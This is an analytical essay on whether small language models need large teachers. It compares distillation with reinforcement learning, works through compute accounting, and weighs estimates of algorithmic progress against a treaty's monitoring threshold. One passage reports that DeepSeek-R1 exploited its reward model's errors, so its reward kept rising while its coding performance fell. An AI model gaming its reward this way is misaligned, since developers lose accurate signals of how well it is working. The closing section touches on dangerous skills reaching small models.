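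The student was Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B base model. DeepSeek trained one copy by reinforcement learning alone for more than 10,000 steps, with 512 attempts per step, or over 5 million in total. It trained another copy on two or three passes through the 805,000 examples, with no reinforcement learning.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, reinforcement learning alone | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
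| Qwen2.5-32B, teacher's examples | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The copy trained with a teacher did better on every test. On AIME 2024, it solved an average of nearly 8 more problems out of 30, over 64 attempts at each. The gap on MATH-500 was small, but both copies scored close to the maximum, and Wu and colleagues found that the test had leaked into the training data of other Qwen2.5 models.

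DeepSeek concludes that small models trained by reinforcement learning alone need enormous amounts of compute and "may not even achieve the performance of distillation". DeepSeek is right to say "may", because the experiment compares two particular training recipes and does not establish the most a 32-billion-parameter model can learn without a teacher.

More reinforcement learning might have narrowed the gap. DeepSeek doubled R1-Zero's maximum response length to 65,536 tokens after 8,200 training steps and reports that the model's performance jumped as a result. The 32-billion-parameter run kept the lower limit throughout and started without the few thousand worked examples that R1 had. But DeepSeek expects that reinforcement learning would have substantially improved the distilled model too, so extra training could have raised both scores.

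The two copies also didn't get equal compute. One searched for its own solutions, while the other received the results of a search by a model with about 20 times as many parameters. The Qwen team's later comparison in GPU hours has the same weakness, since it leaves out the teacher's training. A fairer test would give both models the same total compute, counting a share of the teacher's compute toward the distilled model's total. The result would depend on how many students the teacher's compute is divided among.

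Even so, reinforcement learning without a teacher was enough to beat the best general-purpose models of mid-2024 at competition maths. The copy trained this way scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o, and roughly matched QwQ-32B-Preview, Alibaba's own reasoning model of the same size.

Qwen2.5 may have seen reasoning traces during its general training, so DeepSeek ran a check with Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's o1, the first of the current reasoning models. After about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for Alibaba's own tuned version. A small model can therefore learn to reason at length without copying a reasoning model, though its general training may still have included other text written by language models. DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter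 Qwen model scored 55.5% on AIME 2024, but it had a newer base model, so the gap isn't all due to the teacher.

Earlier in the project, DeepSeek had less success with reinforcement learning on a dense model with 7 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion. Neither improved meaningfully on AIME, and both tended to repeat themselves as their responses got longer. DeepSeek attributes this to the models being too small for reinforcement learning from scratch. But Qwen2-Math-7B did improve, which suggests that specialised maths training can partly make up for a model's small size.

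### What a model can solve in many attempts

A higher score doesn't necessarily mean that a model has learned to solve new problems. It may just solve the same problems more reliably. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to separate the two with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. (The Qwen team's Pass@64 is the same measure with k set to 64.) If a model solves a problem in a fraction p of its attempts, its chance of at least one success is

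1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a test has two problems, and a base model solves each in 2% of its attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first in 90% of its attempts and never solves the second.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@128 |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 2% | 92% |
| After reinforcement learning | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is far more useful if the user wants one answer, but the base model can solve more of the test.

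Yue and colleagues found this pattern when they compared Llama and Qwen2.5 base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning. The trained versions scored higher when k was small, but the base models overtook them as k grew to tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of maths and science problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at k = 128. Results were similar for programming and for maths problems with images. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

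Lucky guesses could have inflated the base models' results, since flawed reasoning sometimes leads to the right number. The researchers therefore read the base model's reasoning on the hardest school maths problems it could solve. For 24 of 25 problems, at least one attempt had valid reasoning. Programming tests are also hard to pass by guessing.

Yue and colleagues also tested a 7-billion-parameter student that DeepSeek had trained on R1's examples. It scored well above its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at every k they tried. They conclude that distillation gave the student new ways of reasoning, while reinforcement learning mostly made models better at finding solutions they could already produce.

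If that is right, most of the skill R1 gained from reinforcement learning must already have been present, though unreliable, in its 671-billion-parameter base model. The students in DeepSeek's experiment would then be learning something that only the large base model had, and a developer without such a model couldn't replace it just by running reinforcement learning on a small one for longer.

That conclusion may be too strong. The distillation result rests on a single student, which learned from 800,000 examples. Many of the reinforcement learning runs used only two sets of maths problems, so the two methods didn't get comparable effort. Leaked questions may also have helped the base models, since many attempts give a model more chances to recall an answer. But leakage can't explain the whole pattern, because Llama showed little sign of it on maths and still followed the pattern.

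Yue and colleagues limit their claim to current methods. They tested six reinforcement learning algorithms, which gave similar results, and found that making 32 attempts per problem instead of 8 during training slightly improved pass@k. They leave open whether much longer training, or tasks where the model interacts with an environment over many turns, could extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model.

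*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) takes the opposite position, as its title states. A curriculum gives the model easier problems before harder ones. DeepSeek's advantage formula shows why this could work, since a batch in which every attempt fails provides no training signal. If a model solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts, a batch of 16 attempts has only a 1.6% chance of containing a success, so training on that problem is almost always wasted. If practice on easier problems raises the success rate to 1 in 50, the chance rises to 28%, and the model can start to learn from the hard problem. Repeating this could eventually enable a model to solve problems that its base version would practically never solve.

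The disagreement is partly about what counts as a new ability. A base model that succeeds once in 256 attempts has the ability in one sense, but a user can benefit only by checking 256 answers. That may be practical for a task with a verifier, and a small base model could then produce the results of a distilled one by using more compute to generate answers instead of further training. Without a verifier, the user cannot easily tell which answer is correct.

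### Small teachers and unhelpful teachers

A teacher may not need to be large. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) uses JustRL-1.5B, which reinforcement learning had made good at reasoning, to teach another model with 1.5 billion parameters. However, DeepSeek had already distilled that student from R1, a very large model.

A teacher's reasoning style can matter as much as its accuracy. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) compared two versions of Qwen3-8B as teachers for the same student. Their average accuracy was almost identical, at 58.98% and 58.92%, but training had made the second write shorter solutions. The student reached 58.96% with the first teacher and 56.88% with the second. The researchers suggest that the second teacher skipped steps that a smaller model still needs.

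*TeacherGRPO* (2026) adapts the teacher to the student before distillation. It reports consistent gains over ordinary distillation on four reasoning benchmarks with Qwen and Gemma models. Its method preserved the teacher's accuracy, while another way of adapting the teacher lowered the Qwen teacher's accuracy by 5.4 points and the Gemma teacher's by 2.3.

Sometimes a student model does better without a teacher. *SPEAR* (2026) compared distillation with reinforcement learning on the same models, and both methods usually improved their maths. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, distillation lowered Qwen3-4B's score from 83.95% to 80.90% and Llama3-8B's from 75.67% to 74.75%. Qwen3-4B was already good at that test, so it had little to gain from imitating a teacher's explanations. In other cases, the paper found that a teacher's explanations gave students useful subject knowledge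 that reinforcement learning did not.

### Learning from correct answers alone

A model can also produce its own training examples. Zelikman and colleagues showed this in *STaR* (2022), before large reasoning models existed. Their method works in rounds:

1. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer to each question.
2. The researchers keep the reasoning that led to a correct answer.
3. For questions the model got wrong, they give it the correct answer as a hint and ask for reasoning that leads there.
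4. They train the model on the examples they kept, then repeat the process with the improved model.

The only outside help is a set of questions with known answers and a few examples of reasoning to start with. But the check covers only the final answer, so bad reasoning that happens to reach it ends up in the training data. The model can also get stuck on problems it never solves, although the hints help with some of them.

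The most extreme example of learning from answers is the Tiny Recursive Model, which has only 7 million parameters. In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) tested it on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other and applies it to a new grid. The model scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. It outscored several large language models of the time, including DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 4.9% on ARC-AGI-2. *Less is More* won first place among the papers in that year's ARC Prize, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

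The model starts with a rough answer and repeatedly improves it. It stores the question, its current answer and a set of numbers that serve as working notes. In one cycle, the network updates the notes six times and then the answer once. It runs three cycles in each round and up to 16 rounds for each puzzle. The network has two layers, but it runs up to 336 times on one puzzle, which is equivalent to passing the puzzle through 672 layers. Like a language model that writes a long reasoning trace, it makes up for its small size by doing more computation on each question.

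It also needed very little data for some tasks. Jolicoeur-Martineau trained a version on 1,000 difficult Sudoku puzzles, and it solved 87% of 423,000 others. Training compared the model's answer with the correct one after each round and did not involve copying a language model.

The Tiny Recursive Model is a counterexample to the idea that a small model needs a large teacher, but a narrow one, because it only fills in grids. It can't read a question in English, write a program or transfer what it learned from Sudoku to chemistry. Even its best design depends on the puzzle. On Sudoku, a version with self-attention, the mechanism that language models use to relate tokens to each other, scored 75%, compared with 87% for the version without it. The model shows that the most efficient known method for a well-defined task may still use far more resources than necessary, and that a new design can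 suddenly reveal this. It provides little evidence about broad skills, because nobody can write a thousand questions that cover the whole of such a skill.

### How a student can pass its teacher

A student that copies everything its teacher writes can only approach the teacher's level, but it may surpass that level if developers select what it copies. Suppose a teacher solves a hard problem in 10% of its attempts. In 32 attempts, it has a 97% chance of solving it at least once. If a verifier picks out the correct solutions and the student trains only on those, the student may come to solve similar problems more than 10% of the time. This method takes more compute and requires checking every attempt.

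Voting can partly replace a verifier. The developer asks the teacher the same question many times and keeps the most common answer. This removes occasional mistakes but reinforces consistent ones. If the teacher answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time and its attempts are independent, the majority of 25 attempts will be right about 85% of the time. If the teacher is right only 40% of the time, that falls to about 15%.

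Microsoft used both methods for Phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters. Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024), in *Phi-4 Technical Report*, say that earlier Phi models largely distilled GPT-4, while Phi-4 surpasses its teacher, GPT-4o, on science and maths questions:

| Test | Phi-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science) | 56.1 | 50.6 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 80.4 | 74.6 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 82.6 | 90.6 |
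| IFEval (following instructions) | 63.0 | 84.8 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 3.0 | 39.4 |

To guard against leaked questions, the researchers also tested Phi-4 on American maths contests from November 2024, held after they had collected its training data. It outperformed much larger models on these too, so its maths ability is probably genuine.

Phi-4's training data included several kinds of information that GPT-4o's answers alone didn't contain. The researchers collected tens of millions of problems and solutions written by people, and found that human questions worked substantially better than synthetic ones. They had each question answered several times, then dropped questions where all the answers agreed, because these were too easy, and questions where no two agreed, because these were too hard or unclear. For the rest, they treated the most common answer as correct. They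 also ran generated programs to check that the code worked.

Phi-4's developers also looked for single tokens (words or parts of words) that strongly affected whether a solution would succeed. They stopped a solution at various points, had the model finish it many times from each point, and checked the results against the known answer. If one token sharply raised or lowered the success rate, they trained Phi-4 to choose the better option at that point. This training signal comes from the known answers, so the teacher's accuracy doesn't limit it.

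In a later stage of training, Phi-4 learned from pairs of responses by GPT-4o, another version of GPT-4 and Phi-4 itself, and GPT-4o judged which responses were better. Using several models can help because they fail on different problems. If one teacher solves only the algebra problems in a test and another solves only the geometry problems, a student that learns from the correct solutions of both can outscore either teacher.

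Phi-4 didn't surpass GPT-4o overall, though. It was much worse at following instructions, and it scored 3.0 on obscure facts against GPT-4o's 39.4. Some of the gap on facts may come from training meant to reduce made-up answers, but the other small models in the comparison also scored below 10. In a trial run, a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on synthetic data beat the previous Phi model on most tests but scored 14.8 points lower on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. Selecting the best of a teacher's reasoning doesn't increase the number of facts a small model can store.

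In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied the reverse arrangement, in which the teacher is the weaker model. They trained GPT-4 on answers from a model at about the level of GPT-2. On language tasks, GPT-4 recovered much of its ability and came close to GPT-3.5, despite the errors in those answers. It could do this because it already had most of the relevant knowledge and only needed the teacher to indicate the task. A small base model has less latent ability for a teacher to bring out, so this result doesn't mean that any student can surpass any teacher.

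Reinforcement learning is the most direct way for a small model to surpass its teacher, because a verifier rewards a correct solution even if the teacher would never have found it. A developer can distil first, so that the student succeeds often enough to learn from its own attempts, and then continue with reinforcement learning without the teacher, as VibeThinker-3B's developers did.

Zhang Yiming, the founder of the Chinese internet company ByteDance, told staff in July 2026 that the company would stop using distillation to improve its models. According to a paraphrase in the Hindustan Times, he said that distillation can keep narrowing the gap to the leading models but makes it hard to surpass them. His view concerns whole frontier models, so it is compatible with a student like Phi-4 beating its teacher on particular tests. He also acknowledged that doing without distillation was causing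 ByteDance to fall behind, which suggests that even a rich company with many skilled researchers is at a noticeable disadvantage without a teacher.

### Tasks without a cheap verifier

Nearly all of these successes are in maths, programming and puzzles, where checking an answer takes almost no effort. Reinforcement learning and self-training both depend on easy checking. *DeepSeek-R1* says that R1-Zero's training worked only because the rewards were reliable, and that a language model checks answers best when it has a known, short answer to compare them with.

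For tasks such as creative writing, DeepSeek had to use a reward model, a neural network trained to predict which response people would prefer. R1 learned to exploit the reward model's errors. During one run, the reward kept rising while R1's performance on programming contests fell. DeepSeek therefore used this kind of reward only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of training, and relied on worked examples for tasks where it couldn't define a good reward.

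Physical experiments are reliable but expensive. The 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained without a teacher made over 5 million attempts. If checking each attempt took a $100 laboratory experiment, the checks would cost more than $500 million. A developer would run fewer experiments, for example by testing only the most promising attempts or by using a simulation, but the model could exploit any errors in the simulation, just as it can with a reward model. A student that copies a capable teacher can skip those experiments, but it will also copy the teacher's mistakes, since finding them would take the same experiments.

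## What a distilled model costs when the teacher is counted

Training a student model doesn't require repeating its teacher's physical experiments, which somebody else has already paid for. General training usually costs much more. The full cost of a small model includes its own general training, its teacher's general training, and the comparatively small cost of transferring a skill from teacher to student.

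### Small models can be expensive to train

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, about 44 times as many as Qwen3-4B's 4 billion, but Qwen3-4B took more compute to train. By the 6ND rule, Qwen3-4B's 36 trillion training tokens required about 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, while GPT-3's 300 billion required about 3.1 × 10²³. A model's size is therefore a poor guide to how much compute its training took. The comparison doesn't show that training has become less efficient, because Qwen3-4B is also far more capable.

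A common rule of thumb, named after DeepMind's Chinchilla model, is that about 20 training tokens per parameter gives the best performance for a fixed amount of training compute. A model trained on far fewer tokens is too big for its data, and one trained on far more is too small to make full use of them. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than 2 tokens per parameter. Qwen3-4B was trained on 9,000, which is 450 times what the rule recommends. With the same compute, Alibaba could have trained a model with 85 billion parameters on 1.7 trillion tokens. That model would probably have been better, but it would have cost 21 times as much to run.

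Overtraining therefore moves compute from running to training. Suppose that a model with 40 billion parameters, trained on 800 billion tokens, would perform as well as Qwen3-4B:

| | 40-billion-parameter model | 4-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Running, per token | 8 × 10¹⁰ FLOP | 8 × 10⁹ FLOP |

The smaller model takes an extra 6.7 × 10²³ FLOP to train and saves 7.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token when used, so the savings make up for the extra training compute after about 9 trillion tokens. A service that handles 100 billion tokens a day would reach that total in three months, but a laboratory that wanted the model for a few experiments would never reach it.

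Overtraining is now normal. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) estimate that frontier models are trained at up to 100 times the Chinchilla ratio of tokens to parameters. They attribute this to the cost of serving users and the cost of reinforcement learning, in which the model has to generate huge numbers of attempts. Part of the rise in capability density therefore comes from extra training compute.

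### The full account of one student

The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on examples generated by R1 is a good case to work through because DeepSeek published most of the numbers. The compute has five parts.

The teacher, R1, started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. DeepSeek reported training the base model on 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

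*DeepSeek-R1* reports that the teacher's reasoning training took 101,000 GPU hours for R1-Zero and 41,000 for R1. Each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision, so the total would be 5 × 10²³ FLOP if the chips had run at full speed throughout. Real training runs well below full speed, so this is a generous upper limit.

**Writing the examples.** At an average of 5,355 tokens each, DeepSeek's examples come to 4.3 billion tokens. By the 2N rule, R1 would need about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP to write them. (This treats all of them as R1's work, although DeepSeek reused some from V3.)

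**The student's general training.** Alibaba reported 18 trillion tokens for Qwen2.5, and the model has 32.5 billion parameters, which gives 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

**Tuning the student.** Two or three passes through the 4.3 billion tokens take between 1.7 and 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP.

| Part | FLOP | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's general training | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 45% |
| Teacher's reasoning training | At most 5 × 10²³ | At most 7% |
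| Writing the examples | 3 × 10²⁰ | 0.004% |
| Student's general training | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 48% |
| Tuning the student | About 2 × 10²¹ | 0.03% |

The estimate for writing the examples is the weakest, because it leaves out the responses that DeepSeek threw away. DeepSeek reports that creating the data took 5,000 GPU hours, enough for at most 1.8 × 10²² FLOP at 16-bit precision. Even with that limit in place of the estimate, copying accounts for only about 0.3% of the total. It would also remain a small share if the traces were ten times as long.

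A small research group could have afforded to copy the teacher. At DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 per GPU hour, the data cost $10,000. Tuning the student would have cost roughly $3,000 if the chips ran at 40% of full speed.

The student's general training took slightly more compute than the teacher's. The student has a twentieth of the teacher's parameters, but it uses nearly as many per token as the teacher does, and Alibaba trained it on more text. Running the student takes only about 12% less compute per token, so distillation mainly saved memory in this case. DeepSeek's smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, also saves a lot of compute, though by the same arithmetic its base model still took at least 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP to train.

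DeepSeek did none of the students' general training, because Alibaba and Meta had already released the base models. The invented software-flaw example also assumed that a base model was available. The copying took 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, but the developer would have needed about 400 times as much compute in total if it had first had to train a base model like Qwen3-4B.

The account also leaves out earlier teachers. Qwen models learn partly from text that earlier Qwen models wrote, so a strict count would include a share of those models' training, and of whatever they learned from, with no natural stopping point. And if every student's account included all of its teacher's training, adding up the accounts would count the same teacher many times.

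### When a teacher saves compute

Whether distillation saves anything overall depends on which of these costs a developer has to pay. Dan Busbridge and colleagues at Apple worked this out for general training in *Distillation Scaling Laws*. They trained models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. The students learned only from the teachers' token probabilities.

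In one set of runs, the researchers distilled six teachers into students of many sizes, each with several compute budgets. In another, they kept four students fixed and varied the size and training of their teachers. A teacher affected its students only through its loss, a measure of how well it predicted ordinary text. A small teacher trained for a long time and a large one trained briefly produced equally good students if their losses were equal.

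They fitted this formula:

L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) × [1 + (L_T / (d₁ L̃_S))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) × [A/N_S^α + B/D_S^β]^γ

L_S is the student's loss, L_T is the teacher's, and L̃_S is the loss the student would have reached by ordinary training on the same number of tokens. N_S and D_S are the student's parameters and training tokens. The other letters are positive constants that the researchers fitted to the data. The last bracket has nearly the same form as an ordinary scaling law, so the student imitates the teacher better as its size and training data grow. The formula matched the measured losses to within about 1%.

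The middle of the formula describes the capacity gap, the finding that a better teacher can produce a worse student. As the teacher improves, the first term, L_T, falls, but the rest of the formula rises because a better teacher is harder to imitate. The student benefits until further improvement raises the rest by more than it lowers L_T, and from then on a better teacher makes the student worse. Where this happens depends on the ratio of L_T to L̃_S, and so on how well each model can learn, not just on their relative sizes. A student that trains on more tokens can make use of a better teacher.

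To compare distillation with ordinary training, the researchers added up the compute. Using the 2N approximation, the total is

C = 6N_S D_S + 2N_T D_S + 6N_T D_T

where the three terms are the student's training, the teacher's scoring of the student's training text, and the teacher's own training. A developer who already has the teacher can leave out the third term. One who has saved the teacher's probabilities from an earlier project can leave out the second too.

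Suppose that a student with 3 billion parameters trains on 1 trillion tokens, and its teacher has 10 billion parameters and trained on 200 billion tokens. The last column shows how much text the student could have trained on without a teacher for the same compute:

| Costs counted | Total FLOP | Tokens without a teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Student's training only | 1.8 × 10²² | 1.0 trillion |
| Student's training and teacher's scoring | 3.8 × 10²² | 2.1 trillion |
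| Student's and teacher's training | 3.0 × 10²² | 1.7 trillion |
| All three | 5.0 × 10²² | 2.8 trillion |

Without counting the teacher's compute, the student only has to outperform a model trained on the same trillion tokens. Counting all the compute raises that baseline to a model trained on nearly three times as many tokens.

Busbridge and colleagues found that when a teacher already exists, distillation beats ordinary training up to an amount of student compute that grows with the student's size. Beyond that, ordinary training catches up, because a student with unlimited text no longer needs a teacher. When the developer has to train a teacher for a single student, ordinary training is better at every budget they considered. They point out that this is to be expected, since otherwise the best way to train a model would be to train a different one first.

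These results cover web-text prediction, where the correct next token is already in the data and a teacher only provides a clearer training signal. In reasoning tasks, a teacher also spares the student from having to search for a solution, which is how Thinking Machines Lab explained its 50- to 100-fold saving. The law therefore can't show that training a teacher for one student is always wasteful, but it is good evidence that distillation doesn't reduce the total compute needed for general training.

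A teacher becomes worthwhile when many students share it. If the teacher costs T, each student costs S and there are n students, then

average cost per student = T/n + S

The next table uses 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the teacher, 3.5 × 10²⁴ for a new 32-billion-parameter base model and 2 × 10²¹ for tuning:

| Number of students | Average, each with a new base | Average, with a free public base |
|---|---|---|
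| 1 | 6.8 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 6 | 4.1 × 10²⁴ | 5.5 × 10²³ |
| 1,000 | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 5.3 × 10²¹ |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 2.0 × 10²¹ |

DeepSeek made six student models itself. When the base model is public, many developers share the upfront cost, so the average cost per student eventually approaches S, the cost of tuning alone. Someone still had to pay the full upfront cost before the first student existed. Each additional student costs S, whether or not the teacher was a good investment.

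### Two readings of a cheap student

People draw opposite conclusions from numbers like these. One argument is that a capable small student shows the cost floor to be low:

1. A student with 4 billion parameters can do the task.
2. So some set of 4 billion numbers is enough, and the capability doesn't inherently require a large model.
3. If the student, its teacher or the teacher's traces become public, they stay public.
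4. Later developers can therefore obtain the capability for the cost of copying it, or of a download.

The opposing argument is that the student leaves the important cost where it was:

1. A working student shows how much memory and compute the finished model needs.
2. It does not show how anyone could have found those 4 billion numbers without help.
3. For broad skills, developers have found them only with the help of expensive models.
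4. A teacher can pass on only what someone has already trained it to do.
5. So the cost of producing a new capability has not fallen.

A small model can be hard to find through training, just as a short password can be easy to type but hard to guess. At 4 bits each, 4 billion parameters have 2 to the power of 16 billion possible settings. That number exaggerates the difficulty, since training makes many small corrections rather than guessing at random. Still, the finished model's size caps the cost of running it but not the cost of finding it.

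DeepSeek's 4.3 billion tokens of examples would fit in about 17 GB, at four bytes per token. Developers with a saved copy can train on it without running the teacher on GPUs, even if the original author withdraws the file. They can also use it on base models that didn't exist when the teacher wrote it. But the file contains only the problems someone thought to ask about, and it can't score a student's own attempts. An open-weight teacher can answer new problems and score those attempts. Anyone with enough memory to run R1 can have it write a new set of examples, on any subject it knows, using about 5,000 GPU hours, as DeepSeek did.

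That premise doesn't hold for a capability that exists only inside a company, or that no model has yet. For such capabilities, the fourth premise of the second argument matters more. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that if nobody has trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation can reduce the compute needed to match a 10²⁵ FLOP model, but it doesn't give access to higher capabilities. This is a little too strict, because students have surpassed their teachers by modest amounts on particular subjects when a verifier picked out the teacher's best work.

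The third premise of the second argument is the weakest because it only covers methods developers have tried. Expensive models might have been necessary, or just the most convenient option for companies that owned them. The Tiny Recursive Model needed no large teacher for its puzzles, and nobody has proved that broader skills require one.

The disagreement therefore depends largely on how much compute it takes to match an old frontier model without a teacher. If developers can soon do this with little compute, the teacher was a shortcut, and the second argument describes a temporary situation. If they can't, distilled students mainly show that copying a model takes little compute.

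### How fast independent reproduction gets cheaper

Researchers measure this as algorithmic progress, the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. The name is misleading because the measure usually includes gains from better data. Most estimates compare published models, but Anson Ho notes in the Epoch AI piece that the usual count of training compute covers only the small model. DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97% of its teacher's performance and used 3% as much training compute. That looks like a thirtyfold improvement if the teacher is left out, but including it brings the total to 103% of the teacher's training compute.

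*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* takes the most care over this. Its researchers first placed models on a common capability scale, C, and assumed that

C = k log F + b

where F is training compute, k is how much capability extra compute buys, and b reflects the quality of the methods and data. From three families of Llama models, they estimated k at 0.168. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore falls by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, each year.

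They left out distilled models because of the problem this section describes. However, they could remove only the ones they knew about, and developers often don't disclose whether a model was trained on another model's text. The estimate also depends heavily on which models are used. Llama 3.1 alone gives a k of 0.12 and a yearly factor of 20, while Llama 2 gives a yearly factor of 4, and the full range runs from 1 to 50.

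*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) gives a higher estimate for "catch-up" progress, which is how quickly the training compute needed to match an earlier model falls. Despite the figure in the title, the median across capability levels is 16× per year, and Scher's overall guess for the next year is 20×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×. Critics reply that later models are more likely to be tuned for benchmarks and to have had reasoning training. Reasoning training is real progress, but it also increases the compute needed to run a model, which a count of training compute leaves out. Copying also helps most with catch-up, because a stronger model already exists to learn from. The estimate therefore can't be used for the compute needed to train without a teacher unless every model that had one is excluded.

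In the Epoch AI piece, Ho's personal best guess is that methods become 10 times more efficient each year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Ho also gives a reason to doubt this estimate. Almost six years separate GPT-2 from DeepSeek-V3, so at that rate the newer model's methods would be about a million times more efficient, although the two designs are not very different. Better data, including text written by other models, could explain some of the gain.

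*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 essay, compares three lower estimates that agree surprisingly well, with halving times of 6 to 8 months, or a factor of roughly 3 or 4 a year. But one is based on the price of running models rather than the compute needed to train them, and another is an informal guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

### Experiments without a teacher

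A cleaner approach is to train old and new designs from scratch on the same ordinary text, without a stronger model's outputs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) did this with small models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, to try to explain an earlier estimate by Ho and colleagues that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

Researchers removed improvements one at a time and measured how much more compute the model then needed. Most of the improvements had cut compute by less than a factor of 2. Their gains also overlapped, so multiplying the separate effects predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over an LSTM, the type of network that was standard before 2017, but the modern design as a whole was only 7.9 times more efficient. Rough allowances for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens and mixture-of-experts designs raised the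 total efficiency gain to a factor of about 76, or about 1.5 a year over 11 years.

The researchers suggest that much of the missing progress appears only in large training runs. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM to reach one level of loss and 29 times less to reach a lower level, so its advantage grew with scale. When the researchers extended the trend to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical amount of training compute for a notable model in 2023, they estimated a total gain of 3,360 times, or a factor of 2.1 a year. The switch to transformers and the Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between parameters and data together accounted for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

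If that is right, developers with little compute have gained much less from new methods than the headline figures imply. This supports the second argument, but "small scale" here means small training runs, at around 10¹⁶ FLOP, not small models. An overtrained model like Qwen3-4B takes more than 60 times that 2023 compute budget to train, so it can benefit from methods that work only at scale, and its developer has to pay for that compute.

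The evidence has large gaps. Gundlach and colleagues trained no model larger than 29 million parameters, and they extrapolate about 100,000 times beyond their largest LSTM runs. They ran no experiments on data and included no methods after 2023, so they left out reasoning training.

Patel and Han provide some of the missing evidence on data. They trained models on combinations of published training recipes and public text collections, one of each from every stage between 2019 and 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. At that budget, better text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The newest recipe and text together reduced it by a factor of about 15 over the whole period, or 1.57 a year. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks and warn that small models may benefit more than large ones from careful selection of text.

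Most of the collections they used were selected from the same web crawl, and they did not test text written by models. So the gain is good evidence of progress that doesn't depend on copying a teacher's answers. Larger models may still have contributed to the gain, since a developer can use one to rate web pages and then train a filter on the ratings.

In January 2026, Andrej Karpathy reported training a model that matched GPT-2 for about $73. The original cost around $43,000 to train in 2019, so the cost fell by a factor of about 2.5 each year, partly because hardware got cheaper. People wrote most of the web pages in his training data, but the filter that selected those pages was trained on ratings from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. GPT-2 is also very weak by current standards.

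| Estimate | Yearly factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small runs | 1.5 | Experiments and earlier estimates |
| Patel and Han | 1.6 | Experiments |
| Gundlach and colleagues, large runs | 2.1 | Extrapolation from experiments |
| Karpathy | 2.5 | Price of one retraining |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 | Published models, known distilled ones removed |
| Anson Ho | 10 | Personal judgement |
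| Scher | 16–20 | Published models and judgement |

The estimates that most reliably exclude text written by teacher models are also the lowest. Copying from teachers probably explains some of the difference, but nobody can yet say how much, because the experiments behind these low estimates also leave out reasoning training, most recent data work and large-scale training. A factor of 2 to 6 a year seems the most reasonable range for developers working alone, though either bound could easily be wrong.

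DeepSeek-V3-Base took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, 330 times the 10²² FLOP at which the draft treaty on superintelligence would begin monitoring. If the compute needed to reproduce a model independently falls by a factor of 20 a year, a developer with no teacher could match DeepSeek-V3-Base below the monitoring level after about two years. At a factor of 6 it would take just over three years, and at 2.1 nearly eight. DeepSeek's tuning of its 32-billion-parameter student, which relied on a free base model and a finished teacher, was already below that level in January 2025.

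## Whether dangerous capabilities pass to small models

DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student learned mostly maths and programming. Whether an equally cheap tuning run could pass on a dangerous skill depends on the skill. Breaking into computers draws heavily on programming, which small models learn well, and a computer can check whether an attempt worked. Making a biological weapon takes specialised knowledge and laboratory skills, and few people could learn those laboratory skills from text alone.

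### Attack skills from harmless examples

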